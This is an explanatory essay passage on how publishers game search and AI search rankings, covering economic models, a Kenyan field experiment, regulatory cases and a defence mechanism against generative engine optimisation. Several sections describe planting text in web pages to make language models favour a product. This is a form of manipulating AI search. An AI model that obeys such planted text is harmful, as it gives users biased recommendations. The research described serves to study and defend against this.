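The first term is the error from giving real quality too little credit. The second comes from uneven faking. Publishers fake in proportion to w, and the platform multiplies the result by w again, so faking changes the final score in proportion to w² and adds to the squared error in proportion to w⁴.

With no faking, the best weight would be 1. With faking, a weight of 1 gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the signal. The best weight is then about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. At that weight, publishers still fake, but they do it less and it affects scores less. But a page two units better than average gets credit for only 1.18 units.

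A platform that simply retrains its model on current data would arrive at a different weight. Publishers would respond each time it refit the weight, until the weight settled at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. That weight best fits the signals the platform observes, but in choosing it the platform ignores that publishers would fake less if the weight were lower. To get the smaller error, the platform must commit to using a signal less than its own data seem to justify.

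This result assumes that the ability to fake a signal is unrelated to quality. If good publishers can raise a signal more easily than bad ones, their effort to raise it is evidence of quality. For instance, a restaurant with happy customers can collect genuine reviews more easily than a bad restaurant can buy convincing fakes. In such cases, Björkegren and colleagues find that the best rule may give a manipulable signal more weight.

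Retraining can also fail to settle. The same paper simulates a rule based on three behaviours, where half the people can manipulate their behaviour with a tenth of the effort the others need. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded. Repeated retraining then swung between rules with errors in the thousands, although each one fitted the latest data well. A rule designed to allow for the response had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate a bad case. In simulations based on their field data, retraining did almost as well as a rule of this kind after about four rounds and then got worse, slightly for predicting income and more seriously for predicting intelligence.

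The way rules are judged helps explain this failure. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) compares a series of rules with the best fixed rule in hindsight, taking into account that people would have behaved differently under that rule. Ordinary machine learning makes the comparison on the data as people actually presented them. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that in some cases any sequence of rules that does well by one standard does poorly by the other. A platform could therefore improve steadily on its usual tests while getting worse at handling gaming.

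Another option is to remove the reason for faking. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) applies this idea to the users of a platform, who adapt to algorithms too. Some TikTok users, for example, changed how they scrolled after learning that it affected their recommendations. The paper argues for algorithms that serve users well enough that they gain nothing by acting strategically. Platforms could, for example, let users choose among several algorithms. This could also keep user behaviour useful as evidence about pages. But the approach works because users and platforms can both want good recommendations, whereas a publisher with a bad page still wants a high rank, however fair the algorithm.

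### A field experiment in Kenya

To anticipate gaming, a platform has to know roughly how hard each signal is to fake. Björkegren and colleagues tested whether this difficulty could be measured and used to build a better rule. They modeled their test on apps in Kenya that offer small loans and score applicants by how they use their phones. People already game these apps. In one reported case, a fraudster spent months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards and then took $30,000 in a day.

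Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans themselves, so they paid people according to an app's predictions about them. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number and timing of calls, but not what anyone said. Each week participants received 100 Kenyan shillings (about $1) for uploading their data, plus anything they earned from that week's challenge.

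In the first of the experiment's two main stages, participants spent some weeks with no incentive to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered random payments for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Text messages were much easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages or calls were easier than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

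In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that a participant had a particular trait, such as a high income or above-average intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either an ordinary rule, fitted to normal behaviour using LASSO, a standard method, or one adjusted to account for manipulation. Each rule used at most three features so that people could understand it. To predict income, the ordinary rule used outgoing calls, outgoing texts and incoming texts. The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

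Some participants learned only which trait the app was guessing. Others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed how much they would earn. The table shows the typical gap between what the rule would pay each person and what they should have received given their true trait, measured as the root mean squared error across eight traits.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Rule that allows for manipulation |
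|---|---|---|
| No incentive to change behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Participants know the trait but not the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants see the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When nobody had a reason to fake, the adjusted rule did slightly worse than the ordinary rule, as the theory predicts. When participants saw the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11% smaller than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). Publishing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%, but switching to the adjusted rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%.

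This is good evidence that anticipating gaming can work with real people and money, but both rules were poor predictors. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and an error of $4.13 is large compared with the average payment of $3.54. For income alone, the difference between the two rules was too small to distinguish from chance. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the researchers say they chose traits partly because the two rules differed on them, a criterion not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this favours traits sensitive to manipulation, so the average benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

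A search engine would also have more trouble measuring the costs. The researchers could offer each participant a random payment and see how they responded, but an SEO agency has good reason to hide its methods. A cheaper approach is to ask people. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to such payments, and the estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules built on these guesses were still much better than the ordinary rule for one trait and about the same for another. Even rough estimates may therefore help, but they can go out of date. Participants had only a few months to find tricks, while an SEO agency can keep looking for cheaper ones.

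### Rewarding claims that the platform can check

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply mechanism design to AI search. It studies publishers who use GEO, in a game that reverses the order of moves in Hardt's. In each round, a publisher looks at the platform's latest defence and rewrites its pages. The platform then compares the old and new versions, infers what the publisher is doing, and updates its defence.

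In simulations, a common defence failed. The platform warned its language model about generative engine optimisation (GEO) in a prompt, while the publisher used AutoGEO, a program that rewrites pages to win citations. Over five rounds, the rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims and invented details, and the answers became less useful than they were without rewriting.

Xu and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why penalties can fade. Each page in their model has a level of quality and a level of manipulation, meaning features added to win citations. The platform chooses how strongly to penalise manipulation. In simplified notation, its best choice is:

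best penalty = max{0, (B − K × ρ) / D}

B measures how much a small penalty reduces the visibility of the publisher's pages. ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation, and K measures the harm from penalising good pages by mistake. D reflects how quickly a stronger penalty stops being worthwhile. If B is 0.6 and K and D are both 1, the best penalty is 0.6 when ρ is zero, 0.3 when ρ is 0.3, and zero when ρ is 0.6 or more.

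If good pages also tend to use clear headings and many quotations, a platform that penalises these features will demote good pages along with manipulative ones. When the correlation between quality and these features is strong enough, the platform does best not to penalise manipulation at all. The theorem holds only for small changes around a given situation, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that it describes a stable outcome when pages can be rewritten without restriction.

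They propose adding a reward. Their system, VCR, has a language model compare each rewritten page with its previous version and count the facts that the new version makes more prominent and the old version supports. The credit rises with this count up to a limit, and the platform subtracts it from the page's suspicion score:

new suspicion score = old suspicion score − credit for supported facts

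The platform then moves less suspicious pages nearer the top of the material that its language model reads. In one example, a rewritten listing for earphones earns credit for three facts by giving more prominence to the battery life, sweat resistance and weight. Phrases such as "industry-leading" earn no credit and may make the page look more suspicious. The publisher can now benefit from making checkable facts easier to find instead of manipulating the ranking.

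Xu and colleagues tested this on three sets of up to 1,000 queries, with five candidate pages per query and three small language models to write the answers. They compared VCR with three other defences: adding warning prompts, removing suspicious pages, and deleting typical GEO phrases. VCR had the highest net score in all nine combinations of query set and model, beating the best alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points. The advantage ranged from 2.2 points, with GPT-4o-mini on research questions, to 24.1 points, with Claude Haiku 4.5 on shopping queries.

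The net score is not a measure of how much better the answers became. It adds the share of visibility that the defence takes away from rewritten pages to the change in the publisher's visibility compared with no rewriting. If V₀ is a page's visibility before rewriting, Vₐ its visibility after rewriting without a defence, and V_d its visibility with the defence, then:

net score = (Vₐ − V_d)/Vₐ + (V_d − V₀)/V₀ = V_d × (1/V₀ − 1/Vₐ)

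As the last expression shows, the score is positive only if rewriting would have gained visibility without a defence. A platform that deterred all rewriting would score zero. The published figures for shopping queries with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite imply that, without a defence, the rewrites made under VCR would have raised visibility by about 19%, compared with less than 1% for those made under warning prompts. The VCR rewrites may have gained more because they were more informative, but this gap accounts for much of the difference in net score.

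Direct ratings of quality show a smaller benefit. On shopping queries, a language model rated answers under VCR at an average of 0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.515 for the best alternatives and 0.506 for warning prompts. The gap was somewhat larger for the rewritten pages, which scored 0.760 under VCR and 0.741 under the best alternative. These results support the idea that a reward can steer publishers towards better pages, but they do not show that users would notice the difference.

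The need for two versions of a page is a serious limitation. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found that about 40% of web pages changed within a week and 8% were new. A new page has no earlier version, so it can be penalized but can't earn credit. The network that promoted a bicycle brand to Baidu's assistant mostly published new articles, and anyone reviewing an invented product would do the same. Honest publishers would also earn no credit for new pages.

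The system also checks whether a rewrite is consistent with the original page, not whether it is true. If the original already contains a false claim, a rewrite that makes the claim more prominent can still earn credit. A review of the fictitious Apollo-9 wristband could pass if its first version described the same imaginary features. Checking claims against other sites missed many false ones when the simulated publisher had created a page to support them.

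The simulation leaves out other parts of the contest. As in the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, publishers do not have to compete to be retrieved, and there is only one platform and one group of publishers. Programs do the rewriting for a fixed five rounds. Xu and colleagues did test VCR on a simulated publisher that had been told exactly how the mechanism worked. VCR's net score fell but stayed well above that of warning prompts. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept only the reward, the score turned negative because the publisher collected credit while continuing to manipulate.

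How the defences rank also depends on what the platform values. The net score gives equal weight to suppressing rewritten pages and to preserving publishers' visibility. Removing suspicious pages becomes the better choice once suppression gets more than about 60% of the weight on shopping queries, or 57% and 53% on the other two sets of queries. That defence cut the visibility of the publisher's pages by about half on shopping queries, so a platform that cared only slightly more about suppression would choose a rule that gives publishers much less reason to improve.

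## The view that profit keeps the contest going

A better scoring rule makes gaming harder, but publishers will keep trying if a high rank is worth enough. Some researchers therefore explain the contest mainly by the money publishers can make from ranking high. On this view, a flaw in a scoring rule matters only once somebody can profit from it, and fixing the flaw achieves little while a high rank is still profitable.

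### When gaming pays

A publisher who cares only about money will game a signal when:

chance of success × prize > cost of faking + chance of being caught × penalty

The prize is the profit from being chosen, beyond what the publisher would have earned honestly. Suppose an AI assistant's recommendation would bring a shop an extra $2,000, and planting articles costs $100. The shop has a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of a $500 penalty. On average, it would gain $200 and spend $150 on articles and penalties, so gaming pays. If the platform halves the chance of success, the expected gain falls to $100 and the shop stops. But if the assistant then attracts twice as many users and the prize doubles, gaming pays again, even though the scoring rule is no worse.

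An operator who expects to abandon an account anyway loses little if a platform closes it. In the network that promoted a bicycle brand to Baidu's assistant, accounts typically lasted a season or two. Tang and colleagues found that 56% of the accounts that joined in 2025 had published no promotional article in the last sixty days of the study. The brand has more to lose, but it may not know how its agency gets results.

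### Why removing some gamers attracts others

The prize also determines how many publishers join in. If gaming one query is worth $10,000 in total, shared equally among the publishers who do it, and each pays $100 to take part, up to 100 will enter, at which point each only breaks even. Doubling the cost to $200 halves the maximum to 50, which may help users, but those 50 publishers still spend $10,000 between them. Only a cost above $10,000 keeps everyone out, because below that a single publisher with no rivals still makes a profit.

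Each departure makes gaming more profitable for those who remain. If 50 of the 100 leave, the other 50 each receive $200 while still spending $100, and their profits attract newcomers until there are 100 again.

This is a problem for takedowns. Suppose the platform removes half of the gamers at random before they collect anything, and the rest share the prize. Each gamer is half as likely to collect but collects about twice as much, so 100 will still enter. A $100 fine for each gamer removed would raise the average cost to $150 and cut the number to 66. If honest pages took the removed gamers' places, and half of the prize with them, only 50 gamers would enter, even without a fine.

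### Why competitors manipulate even when all of them lose

Rank is relative, so publishers also game the rankings to avoid falling behind. If four pages score 10, 9, 8 and 7 and each gains 5 points through gaming, the order stays the same and the publishers' effort gains them nothing. But the last page would have come first if it alone had gained the points, and any page that doesn't gain them while the others do will come last.

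In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested whether AI search creates this kind of pressure. They built web pages for invented products, then asked two AI search services, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to look up four competing listings and recommend one. They varied how many of the four pages contained text meant to make the language model favour that page's product.

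A page gained by manipulating the model, however many competitors were already doing so. But as more pages joined in, all of the products lost recommendations compared with the case where no page manipulated the model. Claude 3 Opus, the model behind Perplexity in this test, often refused to recommend anything when it was given several manipulated pages. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if nobody had attacked. In the example with four scores, the contest only left the order unchanged, while here it also reduced the number of recommendations available.

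Sellers had a strong incentive to be the first to manipulate Bing's recommendations. When Bing chose between the invented cameras and models from established makers, it recommended the invented ones 34.0% of the time without manipulation and 59.4% of the time with it. It recommended the established cameras 57.9% of the time. An unknown seller could therefore match a famous brand without building a reputation.

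These figures describe systems from early 2024, and Microsoft said at the time that it was adding protections. The researchers also controlled all four competing pages and told the search engines which site to search, whereas a search engine must normally retrieve a page before it can rank it. No actual seller made a decision in the experiment, so Nestaas and colleagues inferred what sellers would do from the measured rewards for manipulation.

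### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Competitors who face each other repeatedly might hold back, because each knows the other can retaliate. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out when that threat is enough to deter attacks. In the basic model, two identical sellers offer interchangeable products, and each can attack by manipulating the search engine. If neither attacks, they split the market equally. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has lost value because the answers are worse. Each seller can see what the other has done, and after the first attack both attack in every later period.

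Suppose the market is worth $1,000 a month, an attack costs $30 and has a 40% chance of success, and the market loses 80% of its value when both attacks succeed. One seller's average monthly income is then:

| What the sellers do | This seller's income |
|---|---|
| Only this seller attacks | $670 |
| Neither attacks | $500 |
| Both attack | $406 |
| Only the rival attacks | $300 |

Attacking earns more in any single month, whatever the rival does. Over many months, a seller must weigh the extra $170 from attacking first against the worse months that follow. If δ is the value that a seller places on a dollar next month compared with a dollar today, both sellers hold back when:

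δ ≥ (670 − 500) / (670 − 406) = 0.64

An ordinary business easily meets this condition because it values next month's dollar at more than 64 cents. A seller who expects to be gone soon might not meet it. Raising the cost of an attack to $60 lowers the threshold to 0.53. A one-time cost deters less, so the threshold rises to 0.73 if the $30 buys a tool that works indefinitely.

The next table shows a more surprising result, about defences that make attacks less likely to succeed. It keeps the same market and the $30 cost, but assumes impatient sellers who value next month's dollar at 60 cents, and the totals discount later months at that rate.

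| Chance that an attack succeeds | First month, attacking alone | Each later month, both attacking | Total from attacking | Total from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $870 | $214 | $1,191 | $1,250 |
| 40% | $670 | $406 | $1,279 | $1,250 |
| 10% | $520 | $466 | $1,219 | $1,250 |

When attacks succeed 80% of the time, the sellers hold back because constant attacks would ruin the market for both. Halving the success rate takes $200 off an attacker's first-month income, but it also reduces the damage from the months of retaliation by $288, so attacking now pays better than holding back. The platform would have to push the success rate below about 20% to make the sellers hold back again.

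Hu also considers sellers who can choose how strong an attack to make, up to a cap set by the platform's defences. In this example, the most profitable success rate is about 42%, so lowering the cap from 90% to 50% has no effect. A cap of 30% would reduce the profit from attacking but not eliminate it. If weak attacks cost almost nothing and sellers are impatient enough, attacking is profitable under any cap above zero.

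These results depend heavily on the assumptions. A lower success rate can encourage attacks in this example only because retaliation is permanent and the market loses value when both attacks succeed. If each attack brought just one attack in return, at a fixed cost, a lower success rate would always make restraint easier. The results also depend on how patient sellers are. With these numbers, sellers who valued next month's dollar at 65 cents or more would hold back at every success rate. The model is therefore a good reason to doubt that partial defences always reduce gaming, but weak evidence that they usually increase it.

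It also leaves a puzzle, because most businesses are patient and many of them game the rankings anyway. One likely reason is that they cannot see what their rivals are doing. Hu acknowledges that real sellers see only signs such as rankings and citations, and argues that this makes restraint harder to maintain. A planted article looks like any other article, so a seller who loses rank may not know whether an attack caused the drop. Another reason is that sellers differ, and whether restraint survives depends on the one with the most to gain from attacking. A new brand with no customers has nothing to lose from retaliation.

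Nobody has measured the costs well enough to say which real markets are close to the threshold. Hu divides computing costs of $15 to $450, taken from earlier experiments, by a market value of $1,000 to $100,000 per period. This puts the cost of an attack between 0.015% and 45% of the market's value, so attacking could be almost free or rarely profitable.

### What email spam earned

Email spam shows that gaming can be profitable even with a very low success rate. *Spamalytics* (Kanich and colleagues, 2008) measured that rate. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised sites, so that they could count how many people tried to buy.

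Over 26 days, researchers followed almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. About a quarter reached a mail server, 10,522 led to a visit, and 28 led to an attempted purchase, or one for every 12 million emails sent. The purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen only 1.5% of the Storm botnet's activity, so the whole campaign may have earned about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 a day while it was active. If it had sent spam continuously, it would have made roughly $3.5 million in a year.

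Whether this was profitable depends on the cost of sending. The emails earned about $8 per million, and probably half of that went to the pharmacy. Reports at the time put the retail price of sending spam at just under $80 per million, so anyone who hired a spammer at that price would have lost most of the money. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, at a much lower cost. They also thought the margin might be thin enough for new defences to eliminate. This suggests that a defence can succeed without detecting every message, as long as it raises the cost of making a sale slightly above what the sale earns.

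*Spamalytics* calls the persistence of spam "undeniable testament" that spammers find it profitable. That is a reasonable inference about people who send their own spam. It is weaker when one company pays another to game the rankings, because the hired company can profit while its client loses money.

### The money in AI content farms and GEO

Some publishers earn money directly from visitors by filling sites with cheap AI-written pages and selling advertising on them. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report figures from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. Monthly requests for advertisements from such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. A request is only an opportunity to show an advertisement, so these figures do not measure what the sites earned. If advertisers had filled every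 request at $1 per thousand, September's requests would have been worth $834,000.

In the second quarter of 2026, there were more than five times as many of these sites as a year earlier, but their total traffic had only quadrupled, so the average site had at least a fifth fewer visitors. The entry example predicts this decline when newcomers arrive faster than the prize grows. It also suggests that these sites had become cheap enough to run that people kept opening them despite smaller audiences.

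Other companies sell gaming, or something close to it, as a service. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 providers of GEO services between January 2025 and March 2026. Entry prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month for providers serving English-language markets, and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month for Chinese providers. The providers claimed between 5 and more than 800 clients each. The researchers placed one test order for only $14.

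The size of the whole industry is uncertain. Global Info Research's *Global Generative Engine Optimization (GEO) Services Market 2026* (2026) values it at $1.14 billion in 2025 and forecasts $15.9 billion by 2032. The publisher sells market reports for a living, and the category can include honest work such as monitoring how a brand appears in AI assistants' answers. The 2025 figure is at best a rough indication of scale, and the forecast is a guess about a very young market.

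Counts of what GEO vendors publish are firmer. Tang and colleagues attributed 466,357 promotional articles to 1,985 accounts in the network they studied. The network's main accounts on Bilibili published 2.8 times as many articles in 2025 as in 2024. Most of the growth came from extra accounts, since the number active rose from 349 to 850 while the average per account rose only from 54 articles to 62. The researchers could see only accounts that still existed in 2026, so they may have overstated the growth. They had to infer that the articles were paid for, but it is hard to see why anyone would publish this much to accounts with almost no readers without expecting money.

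It is less clear that the clients get what they pay for. Tang and colleagues asked eight assistants for recommendations in 14 product categories where the network was running long campaigns. The answers named the network's client 52% of the time and the category leader 68% of the time. But clients that had published more articles in the previous year were not named more often. The client appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, but in at most 17% in four others, including cat food. With only 14 clients, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Brands that struggle to be noticed may also buy more articles, which could hide an effect.

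In tests on invented topics with few or no competing pages, Liu and colleagues did find that publishing more articles brought more citations. Across ten AI search services, a topic with one article received 24 citations, and a topic with 20 articles received 128. Citations therefore grew about fivefold for twenty times as many articles, although each number of articles was tested on a different topic. A brand in a crowded category might gain less, because its rivals are also publishing.

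An agency collects its fee either way. Agencies also use the method to find customers. Since 2025, 264 of the network's main accounts have published 2,628 articles advertising GEO services. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants to recommend a GEO vendor, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that the network promotes. The contest could continue even if the average client lost money, as long as brands believed GEO worked or feared their rivals were using it. Trade advice encourages that fear. In December 2025, eMarketer's *Geo Trends & Statistics* called GEO "a strategic imperative" and described brands flooding the internet with content and building whole websites that only AI systems could see.

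### What a platform gains by stopping it

A platform that cares only about money will likewise pay for a better defence only if the defence saves users and revenue worth more than it costs. If a $1 million improvement would keep users worth $800,000, the platform will let the gaming continue, even though the improvement would give people better answers.

A platform may also earn money from the material it would have to remove. Baidu runs both the assistant Wenxin and Baijiahao, a site where anyone can publish articles. In the questions about long campaigns, 41% of Wenxin's citations led to Baijiahao. Baidu could lose some content and traffic on its own site if it removed planted articles. Tang and colleagues do not show that Baidu tolerates the network for this reason, and a system that simply retrieves from its owner's site would produce the same pattern.

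Advertising, however, can give AI search companies a reason to suppress planted recommendations. eMarketer notes that brands whose GEO efforts fail can increasingly buy advertisements in AI search results. A brand that can get recommended for the price of a few articles has less need to buy one.

### People who game for politics or amusement

One objection is that some people do not want money. Nestaas and colleagues point out that an attacker may have an ideological motive, such as spreading particular misinformation. The profit condition can still hold if the prize includes whatever the person values, but a platform cannot remove a non-financial prize by blocking payments or cutting advertising revenue. For example, nobody was selling the invented Apollo-9 wristband, and the broadcaster wanted to expose the practice.

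Evidence from China suggests that commerce dominates, at least in one network, where ordinary goods and services made up 96% of the articles for lesser-known clients, led by consumer goods (36%), health products (17%) and financial services (14%). Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mostly gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies, with ordinary commerce making up at most a fifth. Gaming the rankings seems to have become a routine marketing expense for legal businesses. However, Tang and colleagues started from articles they ordered from a commercial vendor and found further accounts by searching for clients' names, a method that would probably miss a political campaign or a group of pranksters.

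Removing profit would therefore probably stop much of the gaming, but some gamers would remain. In the entry example, if five of the 100 gamers want to spread a political message, they will stay when the $10,000 disappears, and they will reach the top more easily without the other 95. The cost of faking matters more to these people than the prize does, because many could afford $14 to play a joke on an AI assistant but few would spend $10,000.

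## The view that the platform decides what counts as gaming

Some scholars of media and technology doubt that anyone can say neutrally what quality is or who is cheating. They argue that a platform defines quality when it writes its scoring rule, and defines gaming when it chooses which responses to that rule to punish. Claims that platforms misjudge quality, or that publishers profit from fooling them, assume that quality and cheating can be identified.

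### Questions without a best answer

Suppose two travel guides cover the same city. The first scores 9 out of 10 for detail and 5 for being up to date, and the second scores 6 and 9. If the platform gives detail a weight of w and freshness the rest, their scores are:

first guide = 9w + 5(1 − w)

second guide = 6w + 9(1 − w)

The first guide ranks higher if w is more than 4/7, or about 57%. The platform could ask travellers which they prefer, but it would still have to decide whether to serve only the majority or everyone else as well. Its choice also affects how it judges an edit. If a publisher adds five paragraphs of history, a platform that values detail will consider the guide improved, while one that values brevity may consider it padded.

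The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie examined a political example in *Algorithmically Recognizable* (2017). In 2003, after the US senator Rick Santorum made hostile remarks about homosexuality, the columnist Dan Savage asked readers to invent a sexual meaning for the senator's surname. Savage put the winning definition on a website. For most of the next decade, the site ranked at or near the top of Google's results for [santorum]. It dropped suddenly in 2012, while Santorum was seeking the Republican presidential nomination. Gillespie suggests that changes to Google's algorithm may explain the drop.

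Savage's campaign was meant to change the results, as a link farm is. But real people took part because they agreed with it, and some people searching for the name probably wanted to read about the joke. Gillespie argues that a search engine has to separate genuine participation from tactical imitations of it, and that this involves political judgement even when software does the sorting. Google could not have avoided that judgement by leaving the results alone, because doing so would have favoured Savage.

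### When the same practice is permitted or punished

For *Rethinking Gaming* (2019), the sociologist Malte Ziewitz did fieldwork among SEO consultants in the United Kingdom. Clients pay them to respond to Google's measurements, but Google may penalise a response that goes too far. Ziewitz argues that search engines leave the boundary between good and bad optimisation unclear, so consultants have to work out what is ethical and show that they are on the right side. Someone who calls a practice "gaming" is therefore taking part in a struggle over authority as well as describing the practice.

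*Regulating the Information Gatekeepers*, an article in a computing journal, gives examples from the 2000s of how search engines enforced their rules. Google's guidelines warned against cloaking, or showing a search engine different content from what visitors see. Yet the Wall Street Journal showed Google full versions of articles that visitors had to pay to read, apparently without a penalty. In 2008, Hewlett-Packard gave away blog templates containing hidden links to its own pages, and there was no evidence that the major search engines punished it. In 2009, Google demoted its own Japanese subsidiary for paying for online reviews, which suggests that Google did not always excuse itself and that even its employees could misjudge the rules.

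Publishers often learned of an algorithm change only when their traffic fell. The same article describes an educational company whose traffic fell by 70% in one day, from a rate of 14 million page views a month to about 4 million. In 2003, an online seller of oversized shoes, which the article does not accuse of gaming, came close to bankruptcy after an algorithm change lowered its rank just before Christmas.

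Daphne Keller complained that platforms reward a behaviour and later punish it. In remarks that Search Engine Roundtable collected, Keller called this an unavoidable cycle with spam and SEO, and said it had been awful for news organisations. A newspaper that hires ten people to make the kind of video a platform promotes can lose that investment when the platform stops promoting them, even if the videos stay the same.

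In *"Gaming the System"*, Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund (2019) use the term "platform paternalism" for the way platforms present their rules as moral guidance for the people who make content. They argue that the line between legitimate strategy and manipulation is unclear and largely reflects the platforms' material interests. Not every rule is suspect, because platforms and their users can share an interest. Google, for example, would lose users if scams filled its results. The argument is strongest where a rule benefits the platform but not its users.

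### What the platform gains

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The ruling cites a 2020 study in which Google found that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue. The threat of losing users may therefore give Google little reason to define quality as its users would.

Emails released as exhibits in that case show that executives knew about the tension. In 2019, Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that his team was becoming too involved with advertising. He noted that Google could easily increase the number of searches, and with them the chances to show advertisements, in ways that hurt users, such as turning off spelling correction. He was warning against treating that number as the goal, so the emails are evidence that Google had this incentive, but not that it acted on it.

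A platform may also rank its own services against those of other publishers. In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a €2.42 billion fine over Google Shopping. Google's algorithms tended to demote rival price-comparison sites, partly because much of their content was not original. Demoting copied material may well help users, but Google did not apply those algorithms to its own comparison service, which it displayed prominently.

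The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search was still favouring services owned by its parent company, Alphabet, including shopping, flights, trains and lodging. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover. Google says the changes it has made in response lower the quality of its results. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that all the figures behind this claim come from Google. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim because Google holds most of the data on how people use its results.

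Cost affects the scoring rule too. Pandu Nayak testified in the US case that Google ran RankBrain, one of its ranking models, on only the top 20 or 30 results because it was expensive to run. If cheaper signals rank a good page 200th, Google never runs the more capable model on it.

### Europe's case on site reputation abuse

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether one of Google's anti-spam rules unfairly penalised news publishers. The rule forbids site reputation abuse, in which a third party places content on a respected site to benefit from the site's rank. For example, a casino might pay a medical site to host a page of casino rankings.

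PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) reports that Google announced the policy in March 2024 and began enforcing it that May, using human reviewers. At first, Google made an exception for publishers whose editors oversaw their sponsored sections. It removed that exception in November 2024, arguing that oversight does not matter if the purpose is to exploit the site's rank. Google could therefore start treating a newspaper's sponsored reviews as spam even if neither the reviews nor the editors had changed.

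The Current, a trade publication, reports that the German media company ActMeraki complained in April 2025 that the policy was hurting its revenue, and that other publishers' groups raised similar concerns. The European Commission's investigation concerns Google's duty under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, to give publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine (SCL, *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*, 2025). A breach can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

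Google defended the policy in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*. It gave the example of a dishonest payday lender that pays a respected website to publish the lender's content, so that users think they are dealing with the website rather than the lender. Google said that such deals let spammers exploit the host's good ranking and displace sites that don't use these tactics. It added that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied.

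The publishers' association News Media Europe replied to Google's post with a near parody, *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), which reuses the post's structure and many of its phrases. It replaces the payday lender with a respected local newspaper that hosts a sponsor's content to pay for its reporting, and calls this "a legitimate commercial agreement designed to keep the presses rolling". Both sides say they are protecting people's access to good information, but the association's main argument is about money for journalism. A sponsored loan review that pays for excellent reporting can still be a poor answer for someone who needs a loan.

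The two sides disagree most about whether a newspaper's reputation is evidence about its sponsored pages. Suppose a page's score is the merit of its own content plus 5 points inherited from the newspaper that hosts it, and an independent rival scores 5. The table compares a careless sponsored section, whose content is worth 3 points, with a careful one, whose content is worth 7. The last row includes an assumed penalty of 4 points.

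| Treatment of the sponsored section | Careless section | Careful section | Independent rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| It inherits the newspaper's reputation | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| It ranks on its own content | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| It ranks on its own content and also receives a penalty | −1 | 3 | 5 |

Both sections rank above the rival if they inherit the newspaper's reputation and below it if they are penalized. Only ranking each section on its own content puts the careful one above the rival and the careless one below. However, this approach ignores the newspaper's reputation, which is useful evidence if its editors check what sponsors write.

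Google has since moved towards the middle row in Europe. It offered changes in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026), and announced a new approach on 28 August. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), its reviewers' penalties no longer affect what people see in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate a sponsored section so that, over time, it ranks independently of the rest of the site. The penalties still apply elsewhere, so a page can now count as spam in New York but not in Paris.

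The Commission and Google describe the change differently. In Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, a Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy", which he said had unfairly penalised publishers. Google says it has only adjusted enforcement and remains committed to the policy. It warns that applying the law too broadly could stop it dealing with real threats to its results. According to Berry, who covered the case for the German broadcaster DW, the Commission had aimed to finish its investigation within twelve months. Google's announcement did not say that the investigation had ended, and the Commission said it would monitor how Google applies the new approach.

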